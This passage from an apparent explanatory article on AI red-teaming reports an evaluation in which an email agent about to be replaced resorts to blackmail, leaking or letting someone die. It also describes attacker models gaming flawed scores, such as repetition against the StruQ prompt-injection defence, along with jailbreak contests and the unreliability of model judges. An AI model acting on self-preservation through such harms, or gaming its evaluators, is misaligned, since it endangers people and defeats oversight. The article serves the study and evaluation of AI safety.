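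From these, the model produced 7,137 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one fact that changes what the agent should do, such as whether it has permission to act. The model also wrote the marking criteria and checked its own work. Its example of a good answer had to pass, its examples of bad answers had to fail, and at least one fresh attempt at the pair had to fail, so that the tasks weren't trivial.

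The model then trained on these tasks with itself as the judge. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it on tests that other researchers had written. In one, an email agent that is about to be replaced can resort to blackmail, leaking or letting someone die. The model's average rate of such behaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. Training on a much simpler set of prompts, which the model wrote directly from the same subject areas and threats, reduced the rate to 11.6%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the elaborate scenarios, and probably came from training the model on its own reasoning about the Model Spec.

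The purpose was to make a model safer, and a scenario that works for training might be of little use to a red team. The results also don't show whether an expert would have thought of harms that the model missed. People still chose the subject areas and the threats, and adapted the Model Spec from earlier documents, including the constitution Anthropic published for Claude. But a person no longer has to write the first examples.

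### Winning the score without beating the target

An attacker that trains on a flawed score will tend to learn the flaw. Nasr and colleagues saw this with the repetition trick mentioned near the beginning, which their attacker used against StruQ, a defence that trains a model on known attacks so that it ignores instructions hidden in its data. The attacker's score depended on the perplexity of the phrase that the model had to output. Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a piece of text. If the model gives the n tokens of a phrase the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

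(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A phrase whose tokens each have a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100. If each token has a probability of 90%, the perplexity is about 1.1, which would give the attacker a much better score.

A model gives a very high probability to a string that has already appeared many times, so the repetition improved the score. But a model that echoes such a string isn't necessarily following an instruction.

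The attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained exploited ambiguous rules, as in the request for an answer in Chinese described earlier. In another case, the target had to name the first European car brand in the attacker's message. GPT-Red mentioned Audi in a block labelled as database content and BMW in a block labelled as the message. The target answered BMW. The grader treated the whole text as the message, which made Audi the correct answer, so it recorded a failure. Wallace and colleagues describe the target as tricked, but a person who read the labels might well have given the same answer.

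Such cases could also harm the defender, which learns from the same scores. If a model keeps losing reward because it answers in Chinese, it may learn to avoid Chinese.

Both teams used people to catch errors of this kind. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring, and they recommend reading what an attacker writes as well as watching its score. The appeals in their human competition probably corrected mostly wrongful rejections by the automatic check, since entrants had no reason to appeal a success they didn't deserve.

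Wallace and colleagues relied more on automatic filters. They inspected the results of the threat-model checks to see how well the checks worked, and added a filter for jailbreaks that didn't look like a plausible conversation with a user. They also report attacks that exploit ambiguity as a separate category, so their influence is easier to see. They acknowledge that ambiguous tasks and wrong labels remain in their evaluations and sometimes make a perfect score impossible. It took a person to catch the misgraded success among the old human attacks on GPT-5.6.

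### How accurate are model judges?

People can't read every answer when an attacker makes thousands of attempts, so researchers usually have a language model judge them. A model is cheap, doesn't get tired, and in some tests agrees closely with people. In *RedDarwin*, Ma and colleagues had a model grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. Two people independently graded 100 of those answers. One agreed with the model about success on 95 of them, and the other on 96.

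The choice of judge makes a large difference. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three model judges with the labels of two doctoral students in cybersecurity, who labelled 279 conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. The comparison used the F1 score, which is high only when a judge finds most of the real successes and raises few false alarms. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%. The judge in this system also gives the attacker feedback during the search, so a poor one would misdirect the attack as well as misreport the result.

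Simple agreement with human labels can make a judge look better than it is. In one set of human-labelled answers that *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) used, only 21% were successful jailbreaks. A judge that labelled every answer a failure would agree with people 79% of the time while finding none of the successes. On this set, ordinary model judges had F1 scores from 0.07 to 0.58, depending on the model, while a new method scored between 0.61 and 0.69.

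*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. They tested four specialised judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to undisguised requests and 58% of another's.

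This probably understates how well judges do overall, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are easy to recognise. The four judges are also older than the general-purpose models that many researchers now use. But flagged answers are the right sample for checking a reported success rate, since it counts only answers that some judge has flagged.

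False alarms matter most when an attacker makes many attempts. Suppose a target never gives a harmful answer, and a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. After 10,000 attempts, the judge will have flagged about ten answers, and the researcher needs only one to declare the target broken. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. In one comparison, the attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

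Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that the other three had all misjudged.

Consistency between judges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 3,150 answers in ten languages and finds their totals very similar, though less so in Swahili and Javanese. In a smaller sample of 300 answers, people marked 136 as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. These totals are close, but people and GPT-4o may have marked different answers, and could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 of them.

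People can be very consistent too, at least when they have clear criteria. In *Say It Differently* (2025), two experts used the same rubric to label answers as ethical or unethical. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judges were reliable on openly harmful answers but missed some harm expressed in persuasive or rhetorical language. Disagreement between people is a stronger objection to human judging when they haven't yet agreed on what to look for.

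### A contest in which people judged every report

Generative Red Team 2, a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, had this difficulty. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that there was no standard definition of a flaw. The organisers therefore counted behaviour that significantly contradicted the model card, a document describing what the model and its safeguards should do. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) admit that they filled this document with claims the model couldn't meet, so that entrants would have something to disprove.

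CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by one of the winners, stresses that the aim was to find major flaws, not one-off jailbreaks. Entrants had to show that a failure was important, that it contradicted the model card, and that it happened too often to be bad luck. They submitted 200 reports, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was too minor.

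The judges could not always tell from an answer alone whether it was harmful. Some information was dangerous only if the user had bad intentions, and refusing to give it to anyone else would have been wrong. Certain pictures of religious figures are illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The judges also found that their own set-up was at fault in some cases. OLMo's safety filter was supposed to guarantee a refusal when it detected a harmful request, but the organisers had connected it so that it only prompted OLMo to refuse. That choice contributed to many of the reported problems, so neither OLMo nor the filter was solely to blame.

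During the contest, the judges introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 prizes for evidence of a systematic failure. So many jailbreaks came in that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. The same jailbreak could therefore earn a prize on the first day and nothing on the second, although it worked just as well. One security engineer was frustrated by the change but went on to demonstrate broader failures, and earned $2,350 of the contest's $7,400 in prizes.

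McGregor and colleagues write that automatic scoring tools "proved more confusing than useful". But they had only three months to organise the event and had adapted tools built for other purposes, so their experience is weak evidence about what a model could do with the same reports in 2026. CSET argues more broadly that automation works well once an exercise has clear boundaries but can't decide which failures to look for. SIGMA has since shown that a model can propose many specific failures when it has a document to work from. In the contest, though, the judges also had to interpret the document itself and decide how much each contradiction mattered.

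### Experts who start a search and managers who stop it

*Organization Matters*, the 2025 interview study quoted near the beginning, covers 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Eleven of the 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones they had. They complained that the tools were inaccurate or didn't fit their needs, and one said that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking. Another used ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many versions for an attack.

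The participant who said that experts must "perform the cold-start" was a university researcher, who thought experts from each field should write example problems and principles, and developers should then use both to train the tool. This is one person's opinion, and SIGMA has weakened the case for having experts write the examples by producing examples from principles alone. A model may still need an expert's examples in a specialised field with little written material.

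An expert's knowledge isn't always enough either. Psychologists helped one company develop a therapy chatbot. There was nothing wrong with the questions in their standard questionnaires, but users found them confusing or annoying when an AI asked them, so the company shortened the questionnaires. The researchers found that red-teamers rarely consulted ordinary users about possible harms, so many organisations wouldn't have noticed such a problem before release.

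Some of the people interviewed had little choice about what to look for. One received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor the internet, and had to check whether a model would reproduce them. Another said that team discussions never went beyond the assigned keywords. A program could do most of this work, because someone else had already decided what to look for.

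Other testers found serious problems that their managers didn't want to hear about. One team attacking weather-prediction software got into the system behind it and paused the sensors connected to the AI. Their leaders at first liked some of the fake disaster reports, which they thought could attract attention on social media, but later ordered the team to stop because they wanted the defenders to win.

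### Creativity, judgement or authority?

Thinking of a harm that nobody has listed takes creativity. Models can already think of some, at least within subject areas that people have chosen. But a long list of plausible scenarios can still leave out the one that matters most to the people affected. The Nigerian participants who objected to a picture of a cat's eye recognised a harm that an outsider would probably have overlooked, though they weren't especially inventive.

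Deciding whether a harm is serious takes judgement, but a model can often apply a written standard, and people can measure its mistakes on a labelled sample and correct for them. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing methods that calibrate automated work against human experts. This checking would have to continue for as long as the attacker keeps learning, because the attacker will search for cases the judging model gets wrong. Checking is much harder where experts disagree about the standard, because there are no agreed labels to compare the model with.

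Enforcing the choice takes authority rather than skill. The DEF CON judges could stop paying for jailbreaks, and the managers could stop the attack on the weather software, because of their positions, not because they understood the harm better than anyone else. A model doesn't gain this authority by becoming more capable, but an organisation can give it some, for instance by letting the model's verdict block a release. That would be technically easy, since a failed software test can already block one. The people who delegated the decision would still be accountable for it, and they could withdraw the model's authority.
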